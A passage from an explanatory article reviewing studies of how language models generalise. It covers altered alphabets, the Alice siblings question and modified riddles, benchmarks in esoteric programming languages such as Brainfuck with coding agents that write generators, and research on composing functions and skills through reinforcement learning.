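*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, then compared people with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a larger study. All three models did much worse with altered alphabets than with the normal one, while people did about as well with both. The models could usually name the next letter in the new order when asked for it directly, so they had mostly understood that order.

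Webb and colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the altered puzzles also test counting. To find the letter after *t* in a shuffled alphabet, a solver has to find *t* in the list and count the right number of places along, and language models were known to count badly. GPT-4 solved the puzzles about as well as people did when it could write and run code to do the counting, but did as badly as the critics had found when it could not.

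The reply gives convincing evidence that GPT-4 grasped the analogy in many of the puzzles it had failed. A program can look up a letter's neighbour, but GPT-4 still had to work out that it should do so. The reply fits less well with Lewis and Mitchell's check, in which the models could usually find the next letter unaided. Perhaps they could manage one lookup but not several in a row.

A retest from November 2026 shows that models have improved considerably. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five newer models 1,200 of Webb and colleagues' puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, apparently without letting them run code.

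| Model | Steps of one letter (% right) | Steps of two letters (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

The study has no scores for the normal alphabet, so it doesn't give the gap directly. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the shuffled alphabet lowered GPT-5.4's score by at most 0.8 percentage points with steps of one letter and 2.7 with steps of two. All the puzzles use one shuffled alphabet from an earlier study, so it may have been in some models' training data. GPT-5.4 is already several versions old, and this particular gap has probably closed for the best models.

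The gap remains large for some other models. GLM-5.3 solved half as many puzzles when the step grew from one letter to two, although the alphabet was no less familiar than before. Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3% of one of the six kinds of puzzle, which involves correcting a wrong letter in a sequence, but about 75% of the other five. Such selective failure indicates that performance depends on the kind of operation as well as on the unfamiliar alphabet.

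More reasoning effort also improved accuracy. With steps of one letter, GPT-5.4 got 89.3% right at its lowest setting, ten points less than at its highest. The average time per puzzle rose only from 9.1 seconds at the lowest setting to 11.4 at the highest.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

All these variants make the task stranger, and some may make it harder. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, avoid both problems by changing only the numbers in a very simple question: "Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?"

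If Alice has M sisters, each of her brothers has M + 1, because Alice is a sister too. For example, if she has three brothers and six sisters, each brother has seven sisters. The number of brothers doesn't affect the answer, and no version gives Alice more than seven brothers or seven sisters. A solver should get every version right if it understands the question, and every version wrong if it always leaves Alice out of the count.

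Nezhurina and colleagues gave GPT-4 four versions of a problem, 60 times each for every style of prompt. It was right nearly every time on one version and almost never on another. The pattern stayed much the same whether the prompt asked for careful thought or only the answer, so the wording of the instructions can't have caused the difference.

The researchers also ran controls that kept the first sentence about Alice and changed the question. One asked how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), another asked how many siblings Alice has (N + M), and a third asked for the total number of girls (again M + 1). Models consistently solved all the controls, so GPT-4 was not confused by families or small numbers. Models could count Alice as a girl but still often failed to count her among a brother's sisters.

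A model can also learn this puzzle without learning anything more general. Fine-tuning on problems of this type took Llama 3.1 8B from zero to strong scores across the versions. Nezhurina and colleagues also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on versions of the problem from before and after the model's release, and found signs that the older ones had leaked into its training data. The original question has been on the web since 2024, so a perfect score on it today would be weak evidence that a model can generalise.

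Reasoning models did better on average, but the results of o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 still varied widely between versions of equal difficulty. A larger model, o1-preview, apparently avoided this. An earlier edition of the study, *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), includes a harder problem with cousins, aunts and uncles. Most models did very badly on it, but o1-preview solved all six versions with no noticeable variation in its results.

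These reasoning models date from late 2024 and early 2025. There seem to be no published results for the models of 2026, so the size of any remaining swing is unknown. It would be easy to measure with newly written families, as long as each version ran many times, because a single correct answer can't show a swing.

### Do people find the variants harder too?

Most people would also be slow and make mistakes in base 9. If they lost as much accuracy as the models did, the models' losses would hardly show a special weakness. Wu and colleagues expected people to do worse under time pressure but not with ample time to think and revise. They tested only models, so they did not check this prediction.

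Testing this requires scores for both people and models on the original task and the variant. The useful measure is the models' absolute gap (the points they lose on the variant) minus the human gap. It is zero if people and models lose the same number of points when the rule changes, and positive if models lose more.

Whether people handle altered letter-string puzzles better than models depends on the variant. Lewis and Mitchell found that people coped with altered alphabets much better than the GPT models of the time. But in the study by Webb and colleagues, people solved only 51.5% of the puzzles that combined a shuffled alphabet with steps of two letters. Four of the five models in the 2026 retest beat that score, GPT-5.4 by 46 percentage points. The Alice problem doesn't require a comparison with people, because each model is compared with itself on questions designed to be equally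 hard.

The clearest human data come from *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), which took 30 well-known riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides in on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the name of the horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so no trick is needed.

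The researchers gave both versions to 100 adults and to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| | Original riddles (% right) | Altered riddles (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| 100 adults | 50.5 | 80.5 |

After the change, models scored 34 points lower and people scored 30 points higher. The altered riddles were easier for people, so difficulty can't explain why models did worse on them. In about nine out of ten of their errors on these riddles, the models answered as if the riddle still had a trick.

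The figure of 64 points overstates the models' weakness in one respect, because they had memorised many of the originals and their 84.9% partly measures memory. Given the first 40% of a riddle, some models could continue it almost word for word, for up to 43% of the riddles. It is fairer to compare scores on the altered riddles alone, 50.7% against 80.5%. Memory hurt the models even there. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

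People also have to learn when to look for a trick. Fascendini and colleagues cite an experiment in which children aged three to seven learned only gradually to tell trick questions from ordinary ones. Not all models fail, either. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the great majority of the altered riddles literally and got 91% right across both versions, while each of the other eight models answered more than a third of the altered riddles as if they contained a trick.

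All nine models answered without an extended reasoning mode and were asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, whereas the adults had no time limit. A few seconds of extra reasoning removed most of GPT-5.4's errors on the shuffled alphabet, and it might well do the same on the cowboy question.

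## Can models program in languages they have rarely seen?

A new programming language changes far more than a number base or the order of an alphabet. The problem may stay the same, such as adding two numbers, but all the rules for writing the solution are different. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models in five *esoteric languages*, which people invented as jokes or experiments rather than for practical work. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and almost none in the esoteric languages.

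In June 2026, Sharma, Chopra and a colleague gave the same problems to *coding agents*, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and read the results over many steps. The best agent solved nearly all the problems in the four languages tested, so the earlier scores, from March, can't be a fixed limit on what models can do.

### How Brainfuck and Unlambda work

A Brainfuck program works on a long row of cells. Each cell holds a whole number from 0 to 255, starting at 0, and a pointer marks the current cell. There are only eight commands:

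| Commands | Effect |
|---|---|
| `>` and `<` | Move the pointer one cell right or left |
| `+` and `-` | Add 1 to the current cell or subtract 1 from it |
| `,` and `.` | Read one character into the cell or print the cell as a character |
| `[` and `]` | Repeat the commands in between until the current cell is 0 |

Suppose the first two cells hold 5 and 2, and the pointer is on the second. Each round of the program `[-<+>]` subtracts 1 from the second cell, moves left, adds 1 to the first cell and moves back. After two rounds the cells hold 7 and 0, so the loop stops.

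Adding numbers that someone types is much harder, though it takes only one line in Python. The number 12 arrives as two characters, with the codes 49 and 50, and no cell can hold more than 255. To add 999 and 1, a program has to store the digits in separate cells, carry from one to the next and turn the result back into characters.

Unlambda has no cells, variables or numbers. Its programs consist of functions applied to other functions, and three basic ones do most of the work:

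```
i x     = x
k x y   = x
s x y z = x z (y z)
```

These three are enough to build every function of the λ-calculus. For example, `twice` is `s (s (k s) k) i`. Given f and x, it reduces like this:

```
s (s (k s) k) i f x
→ s (k s) k f (i f) x
→ k s f (k f) (i f) x
→ s (k f) (i f) x
→ k f x (i f x)
→ f (f x)
```

Instead of brackets, Unlambda puts a backtick in front of each application:

```
twice = ``s``s`kski
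```

Hardly anyone could guess from this string that it applies a function two times.

The other three languages are also unusual. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of commands that the computer can read in any of four directions. A Whitespace program consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. A Shakespeare program looks like a play in which the characters' speeches set and print numbers. In principle, all five languages can compute anything that Python can.

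### The first results

To estimate roughly how rare each language is, Sharma and Chopra counted the projects that programmers had tagged with it on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Python had between 340 and over 60,000 times as many projects as each esoteric language. AI companies also have little commercial reason to train models on the esoteric languages.

The 80 problems come in four levels of difficulty. The easy ones include adding two integers and counting vowels, and the hardest include finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. A program had to pass six tests to count as correct. The models received documentation for the language, had no web access and could write at most 32,000 tokens per answer.

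Sharma and Chopra tried five ways of prompting. The simplest gave the model only the documentation and the problem, and another added three solved examples. The other three let the model run its program, see the result, and revise the program up to five times. In one of these the model worked alone, in another it had advice from a critic, and in the third it had both a planner and a critic.

These are the best scores by any of the five models under any method:

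| Language | Projects on GitHub | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The 11.2% is nine problems out of 80, and the 1.2% is one. No model solved any problem above the easy level in an esoteric language.

Solved examples raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points. They helped more in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025), which tested four other languages. In Pyth, they raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. Sharma and Chopra point out that Pyth derives from Python, so an example can help a model use what it has already learned.

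It is unclear which models produced the March scores. The later version of the paper lists GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, but an earlier version lists GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 with identical scores for every language and method. Three newer models are very unlikely to get exactly the same scores as their predecessors throughout.

### Invalid programs and wrong answers

Some of the programs were invalid, meaning that they broke the rules of the language and could not run. Others ran but printed the wrong answer. In the earlier version of the paper, 15–20% of the programs in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 were invalid and 35–60% gave wrong answers. In Whitespace and Unlambda, 90–100% were invalid. Sharma and Chopra conclude that the models had learned the grammar of the more common languages but not how to express an algorithm in them, and had not learned even the grammar of the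 rarest.

The division may be less clear-cut than this. The project's website, also called *EsoLang-Bench*, reports that 74.6% of Unlambda errors came from invalid programs, and that 93.4% of Befunge-98 errors were failures while running, such as endless loops, rather than wrong answers.

Whitespace is a special case because a model could know a fair amount about the language and still score 0%. Even when told to write nothing but spaces, tabs and line breaks, the models added an introduction in English or the marks that usually surround code in a chat. English sentences contain spaces, which Whitespace treats as part of the program. Sharma and Chopra found that the models' tokens did preserve runs of spaces and tabs, which ruled out their initial suspicion that they might not.

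### The same problems with files and an interpreter

The follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), tested six agents. Each agent worked through a language's 80 problems in a fixed order. It could run programs any number of times and keep its files for later problems. It could submit up to three programs per problem, and wasn't shown the inputs or expected outputs of the six hidden tests.

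| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

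("Xhigh" is a setting for how much the model reasons.) The researchers ran everything three times, and no agent's score in any language varied by more than two problems.

The agents differ much less on ordinary programming. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real Python projects, all six scored between 73.0% and 79.6%. Kimi K2.5 was less than two points behind GPT-5.4 xhigh on this test, but 88 points behind in the esoteric languages. An agent's score in Python is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will program in an unfamiliar language.

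### Programs that write programs

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs directly. For the fourth problem, adding two integers, it wrote a 1,884-character program that failed. It then wrote a Python library that generates Brainfuck. The library produced a 24,500-character program that passed all six tests.

Such a library keeps track of where the pointer is. If the pointer is on cell 3 and the next number is in cell 7, the Python command `goto(7)` adds `>>>>` to the Brainfuck program. Other commands write the loops that copy a cell or add two long numbers digit by digit. The agent can name cells and reuse its commands in later problems. In a separate session, Opus 4.6 planned a program for the least common multiple around code it had already written for multiplication and the greatest common divisor.

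Sharma and colleagues call this *metaprogramming*. The strongest agents often chose it for Brainfuck and Befunge-98, although the prompt didn't suggest it. It worked about as well when the generators were written in languages other than Python. GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 79 of the Brainfuck problems with Python, 79 with Rust and 77 with JavaScript.

When the researchers forbade generators, Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 29 instead of 79. To enforce the ban, they took away the agents' command line. This may also have kept the agents from using other helpful scripts, such as ones for running many tests, so the drop probably somewhat overstates how much the generators helped.

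The researchers then tried to pass the method on to weaker agents. Some received written advice based on Opus 4.6's work, which told them to write a generator, build reusable parts and test everything. Others received the advice together with helper code. These are the numbers of problems they solved, out of 80:

| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
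| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The two mid-level agents apparently couldn't turn the idea into working code by themselves. The helper code contained no finished solutions, but for Brainfuck it included commands for doing arithmetic on long numbers and printing them. Those are the hardest parts of many of the problems, so the helper code gave the agents much of the answer. The improvement in Befunge-98 is harder to explain, because there the helper code was only a small simulator and the agents already had an interpreter.

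More test runs didn't help every agent. Sharma and colleagues limited agents to 3, 5, 15 or 30 test runs per problem, or set no limit. Opus 4.6 did better with more runs in both languages, while Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom throughout. Opus 4.6 also solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet 4.6, so it didn't succeed just by writing more.

### What changed between March and June

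The problems were the same in both studies, but almost everything around them was different:

| | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Five | Four, without Unlambda |
| Length limit | 32,000 tokens per answer | 32,000 tokens per turn, over many turns |
| Trial runs | None, or up to five revisions | Unlimited |
| Details of the tests | None, or inputs and correct outputs | No inputs or correct outputs |
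| Earlier work | Each problem starts afresh | Files remain available |

The March methods with revisions were easier in one respect, because the model saw the tests it had failed and the correct outputs. This evidently helped much less than being able to experiment freely and build on earlier work.

Generators account for only part of the improvement. Even without them, the two best agents solved 27 and 29 Brainfuck problems in June, while the best model in March solved five. An interpreter alone isn't enough either. In the earlier version of *EsoLang-Bench*, two coding agents that could run their programs, Codex and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, solved only 13.8% and 12.5% of the Brainfuck problems. Claude Opus 4.6 may have done so much better because it was a newer model, could keep its files, or had better instructions.

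The instructions changed between March and June. The June Brainfuck guide included a new warning that typed numbers arrive as characters, which it described as the most common source of errors. In Shakespeare, the line "You are 72." is presented as part of a working program in the March paper but listed as invalid in the June guide. Some of the March failures may therefore have come from the documentation or the interpreter.

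Whitespace gives the clearest evidence that models could do better than 0%. Three agents solved all 80 problems in June, and even Haiku 4.5 solved 65. Sharma and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how. Their web page for the follow-up says that the agents solved Whitespace problems without a generator and that the ban hardly affected them, but an appendix to the paper describes an 84-line generator that Opus 4.6 built before its first Whitespace problem. Perhaps the agents used generators when they could but did not need them. Either way, they could write correct Whitespace programs once they had suitable tools.

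The researchers also changed how they described the benchmark. The website for the first version presents the scores as evidence of memorisation rather than "genuine programming reasoning" and refers to "a hard ceiling on current reasoning capabilities". An abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* for the 2026 ICLR conference adds that examples in a prompt mainly activate what a model learned in training and do not enable "genuine learning".

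The later version of the paper keeps "genuine reasoning" in its title, but its abstract describes a test of how well models carry problem-solving over to unfamiliar languages. It still uses the word "ceiling", though it acknowledges that only a controlled experiment could show that scarce data causes the failures. In the follow-up, Sharma and colleagues say they don't claim the languages were absent from training, and they describe the best agents as building a working model of a language during the session. The agents did this without any change to their weights, so the claim that prompts can't support genuine learning was too strong.

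### Aren't these languages hard for people too?

Few programmers could write a prime counter in Brainfuck, so a model's failure to do so may not reveal a special weakness. Sharma and Chopra have no scores for people, but one of them solved most of the problems in all five languages using only an interpreter and the documentation that the models received. This shows that most of the problems can be solved with that information. However, unlike the models in March, the author could test each program as often as necessary.

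Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone can't explain such low scores, because models can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and write good programs in Rust, a less common language than Python. The comparison with mathematics isn't very convincing, because an olympiad proof may need a clever idea but is usually short and in a notation designed for people. A Brainfuck program for adding two numbers can be thousands of symbols long, and one misplaced `>` can break it.

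The ban on generators provides better evidence. GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 79 Brainfuck problems with a generator and 29 without. Brainfuck was equally rare in its training data both times, so rarity alone can't explain the 50 additional failures. The model evidently knew the language's rules well enough to write a generator, but often made mistakes when it had to track every cell itself.

How awkward a language is to write seems to matter more than how rare it is, at least among languages that are all very rare. Brainfuck has about 16 times as many GitHub projects as Whitespace, yet the six agents solved an average of 35% of the problems in Brainfuck and 84% in Whitespace. They solved 48% in Shakespeare, the rarest of the four languages.

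Researchers could separate the effects of unfamiliarity and awkwardness by inventing a language with ordinary variables and loops but new words and grammar. If models failed in it but succeeded in an equally complex familiar language, awkwardness couldn't be the reason. Sharma and Chopra suggest going further by varying how much of an invented language a model sees in training. They planned to update the benchmark on 1 November 2026 with at least 40 new, private problems.

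Unlambda remains an open case. Sharma and colleagues left it out of the follow-up because its interpreter was too slow, and nobody seems to have published newer scores. But leading models can already write programs in the λ-calculus, as λ-bench showed, and translating those programs into Unlambda's basic functions is mechanical. To remove a variable x from an expression, one applies three rules:

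```
x alone              → i
E, which has no x    → k E
A B                  → s (A without x) (B without x)
```

For example, removing x from `f x` gives `s (k f) i`. An agent could turn these rules into a short Python program and write its solutions in λ-notation, though printing and repetition would need extra care. So a strong agent with a faster interpreter would probably solve far more than one problem in 80.

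## When do models combine known skills in new ways?

An agent that writes a Brainfuck generator combines skills it already has, such as programming in Python and following the rules of a small language. Models can still fail at much simpler combinations, where they answer each half of a question correctly but not the whole question.

Suppose a model knows that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and that Boyne was born in 1971, but gives the wrong year when asked in a single question for the birth year of the book's author. Let x be the title, f the function that finds a book's author and g the function that finds a person's birth year. The model can get from x to f(x) and from f(x) to g(f(x)), but not from x to g(f(x)) in one step. Mathematicians call applying one function to the output of another *composition*.

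Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measure such failures with the *compositionality gap*:

gap = (both steps right but combined question wrong) / (both steps right)

If a model gets both steps right for 60 out of 100 books but gets the combined question wrong for 21 of those 60, its gap is 21/60, or 35%. The other 40 books don't count, because a missing fact could explain a wrong answer there.

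### From "jump twice" to multiplication

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a test of whether neural networks can combine known skills in new ways. It uses a miniature language of commands in which "walk twice" means WALK WALK. Lake and Baroni trained networks from scratch on many commands but included "jump" only on its own. The networks learned "jump", "walk twice" and "run twice", but almost always failed on "jump twice".

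Different training can remove this weakness. Khandelwal and Pavlick cite work from 2020 in which a pretrained language model matched or beat networks designed for such tests. In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small grammars, changing the meanings of the words each time so that memorising them was useless. The network could then learn a new grammar from a few examples and combine its words about as systematically as people did.

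In *Faith and Fate*, also from 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested language models on multi-digit multiplication because it breaks down into single-digit products, carries and sums. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right and did far worse on longer ones. The researchers argued that transformers match pieces of calculations they have seen instead of carrying out the whole method, and that early mistakes spread to later steps. Agents can now run Python for such calculations, but without tools, small open models from 2025 still failed many of the base-7 multiplications described earlier.

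### The gap in newer models

Khandelwal and Pavlick used 18 tasks, of which these are five:

| Task | x | f(x) | g(f(x)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the opposite, then translate into Spanish | bogus | authentic | auténtico |
| Find the author, then the birth year | The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas | John Boyne | 1971 |
| Find the country, then its capital | Taq-i Kisra | Iraq | Baghdad |
| Add 100, then double | 922 | 1022 | 2044 |
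| Drop the last letter, then reverse | responsible | responsibl | lbisnopser |

The prompt showed ten solved examples, each with only x and the final answer, and then a new x. Llama 3 with 3 billion weights failed on 20% to 100% of the problems for which it knew both steps, depending on the task. Across tasks, the share of problems for which it knew both steps didn't predict how often it could combine them.

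The researchers then compared a wider range of models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples each:

| Comparison | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion weights | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o to o4-mini, which reasons first | 49% | 18% |

Increasing model size helped less and less, and the gap didn't shrink at all between the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Reasoning helped o4-mini a lot, presumably because it could write down the author before looking for the birth year, though OpenAI doesn't publish enough about either model to rule out other differences. The newest of these models dates from April 2025, so the gap may well be smaller in the leading models of late 2026.

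Ambiguous prompts may explain part of the gap. Someone who sees a list of book titles, each with a year, will probably assume the years are publication dates. A model that makes this mistake has misunderstood the question rather than failed to combine two facts.

*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) joined pairs of school mathematics problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Most models of the time did worse on the pairs than on the separate problems, and the drop was largest for smaller, cheaper and mathematics-specialised models.

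### Does the model work out the middle step?

A model that answers a combined question directly may still find the intermediate value internally. A transformer processes its input through a stack of layers, and a method called the *logit lens* converts the activity in a middle layer into words, as if that layer were the last one. If a model is asked for a word's opposite in Spanish, and the logit lens shows "authentic" halfway through the stack and "auténtico" near the end, the model probably found the English opposite and then translated it.

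Khandelwal and Pavlick found this pattern in Llama 3 for nearly every word in the Spanish task. But when the model gave the birth year of a film's director, they almost never found a trace of the director. Even for similar sums, whether a trace of the intermediate number appeared depended on whether the model had to add 10 or 100 before doubling. Overall, 82% of examples showed either a strong trace of the intermediate value or hardly any.

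The way the model represents words best predicted how strong a trace of the intermediate value it showed. The model turns each word or name into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. In some tasks, roughly the same shift leads from every x to its answer. If one shift took every film title close to the right birth year, the model could make that shift without working out the director. The researchers fitted the best single shift for each task on 100 examples and checked how close it came on the rest. The better the shift worked, the weaker the trace of an intermediate value (r² = 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect relationship).

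Going straight to the answer was not clearly worse, as accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate value appeared (r² = 0.22). Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the stepwise method to generalise better to new combinations, because a model that identifies a film's director can then find the director's birth year or nationality, whereas a direct shift from films to birth years doesn't help it find the nationality. They didn't test this. The logit lens can also miss information that a model stores in another form, although a second decoding method gave similar results.

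An experiment with small transformers suggests that the arrangement of the training data can determine which method a model learns. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) gave models a task that combines powers and remainders. If the task uses the numbers 2 and 10 and the input is 3, the model has to find 2³ = 8, then 10⁸, and give the remainder after division by 59, which is 15. The model isn't given the 2 or the 10 and must infer them from examples.

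One group of models trained on sequences that contained examples of each single step, followed by examples of the combination. Another group trained on the same kinds of examples, but with single steps and combinations in separate sequences. The researchers tested both groups on pairs of numbers that had not occurred together in training.

Models in the first group could often answer a combined question before seeing any combined examples, and the intermediate value was easy to read from their internal activity. The value mostly wasn't easy to read in the second group, though those models also reached high accuracy after enough combined examples. The first group failed when Lee and colleagues showed them single steps that didn't match the combination, so they had evidently been relying on the steps. Models trained with many combined examples per sequence used a mixture of the two methods.

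### What does reinforcement learning add?

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers. It might teach a model to combine skills, or it might only make the model more consistent at combinations it could already manage. To find out, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters and gave them meaningless names. For example, `func_16` removes a character if it repeats the one before, and `func_15` puts « and » around every character. The order makes a difference:

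```
func_15(func_16("aab")) = «a»«b»
func_16(func_15("aab")) = «a»«a»«b»
```

In the second line, `func_15` has already separated the two a's, so `func_16` finds nothing to remove.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B until it could apply the functions by name without seeing their definitions. They then split the functions into two groups, trained the model further on one group in one of three ways, and tested it on combinations of functions from the other.

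| Further training | Two functions (% right) | Three functions (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25 | Near 0 |
| Imitating correct solutions to two-function problems | 15 | At most 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64 | 27 |

The model in the last row also solved about 15% of problems with four functions, although it had never trained on more than two. When the other models failed on three-function problems, they mostly misread the nesting or ignored it, for instance by analysing only one function. The last-row model, trained with reinforcement learning on two-function problems, never ignored the nesting, and its most common error was to get a single function wrong.

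On problems with five functions, the original model fell further behind the model trained with reinforcement learning as attempts increased, from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. It did begin to catch up on problems with one or two functions. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only brings out answers that a model could already give occasionally, but if so, more attempts should have narrowed the gap on the five-function problems too. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result for a transformer whose pretraining data was fully known.

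The same approach works on ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) links problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. After reinforcement learning on linked pairs, a model with 4 billion weights solved 69% of chains of three, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the unlinked problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78% and 58%. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised mathematical skills only separately. They often got more than 69% right on each skill but usually failed when a problem needed two of them.

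*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter condition. In its arithmetic tasks, a model that could already solve the separate problems benefited from reinforcement learning on chains of three to five only if it had seen some two-part chains in earlier fine-tuning. The paper notes that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers the model happens to produce. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve some two-function problems, whereas a model with no practice in combining problems may never get a chain of three right.

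The form of a combination also matters. In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 16 from 2, 3 and 5 with (3 + 5) × 2. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that what models learned through reinforcement learning carried over to problems with more numbers and to arrangements of brackets that had not come up in training. But the models stayed weak on expressions with most of the nesting on the right, such as 2 × (9 − (4 − 3)). This may be because a model writes from left to right, so it has to write "2 ×" before it has worked out the rest.

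### Practising parts and practising wholes

In September 2026, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared practice on single skills with practice on combinations more systematically. They used data structures, which are standard ways for programs to organise data. A single-skill task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task continues from there:

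```
[1, 2, 4, 3]
delete position 0       → [2, 4, 3]
insert 5 at position 1  → [2, 5, 4, 3]
```

The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on either single operations or sequences of operations, for the same number of training steps. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30. Training on sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations. Training on single operations often improved performance on those operations but carried over poorly to sequences, especially when insertions and deletions alternated. A small test with calls to software tools showed the same asymmetry.

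He and colleagues also explain mathematically why this should happen. Under their assumptions, a model that has practised single operations fails a sequence with a probability of at most

C × ε,

where ε is its error rate on single operations and C measures how well those operations covered the situations that come up in the sequence. For a sequence of T steps, C is at least T. With an error rate of 1% and 30 steps, the formula therefore guarantees a failure rate of no more than 30% at best. If one of the situations was ten times rarer in practice than in the sequence, C can rise to 300 and the formula guarantees nothing. In the other direction, a model that usually gets whole sequences right must usually get their first steps right too, so practice on sequences should carry over to single operations.

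Practice on combinations helped much less when the new task needed a skill missing from the practice. The researchers trained a model to build binary search trees, which organise numbers by whether each is smaller or larger than those already in the tree. They then tested it on KD-trees, which organise points in a plane. Building these also requires dividing a set of points along one of the two dimensions. The improvement was small, while training directly on KD-trees brought a much larger one. The gains were also modest when the tree problem was written as a story about patients booking appointments, which the model first had to translate into tree operations.

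### Skills that work alone but not together

In all these experiments a model learned its skills in one set of weights. Developers can also keep the weights fixed and store each skill separately, for example as a *soft prompt*, a block of learned numbers that takes the place of words in front of the input. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), a paper from November, tests whether such blocks can work together. One of its skills moves the first digit of a number to the end, and another swaps neighbouring digits:

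26647378 → 66473782 → 66747328

With both blocks in the same prompt, no model's mean accuracy over all pairs of skills exceeded 7.6%, either on digits or on a second task that involved editing records. When the models applied one skill and then applied the other to the output in a new call, mean accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%.

This was partly because many blocks worked only in one position. In one test, an empty gap of 20 positions between the block and the input disabled 63 of the 66 digit skills. Training the skills with other material in that gap made them less sensitive to position, but most still failed next to another learned skill.

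Training the blocks alongside particular partners raised median accuracy on combinations to 98.0% and 95.3% in two Qwen models. When the researchers replaced those partners with other blocks that performed the same operations and worked well alone, accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. The training had apparently fitted each block to its particular partners rather than to the operations they performed.

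Soft prompts are an unusual way to store a skill, and none of these models had more than 7 billion weights. Plain English instructions combined better than soft prompts. When the 7-billion-weight model read a short document about each record edit, with two worked examples, it made both edits in one call about as well as in two calls on 17 of 29 pairs. When the two edits concerned different fields, it did so on 16 of 18 pairs, while soft prompts failed on all 18.

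### A hundred nested functions

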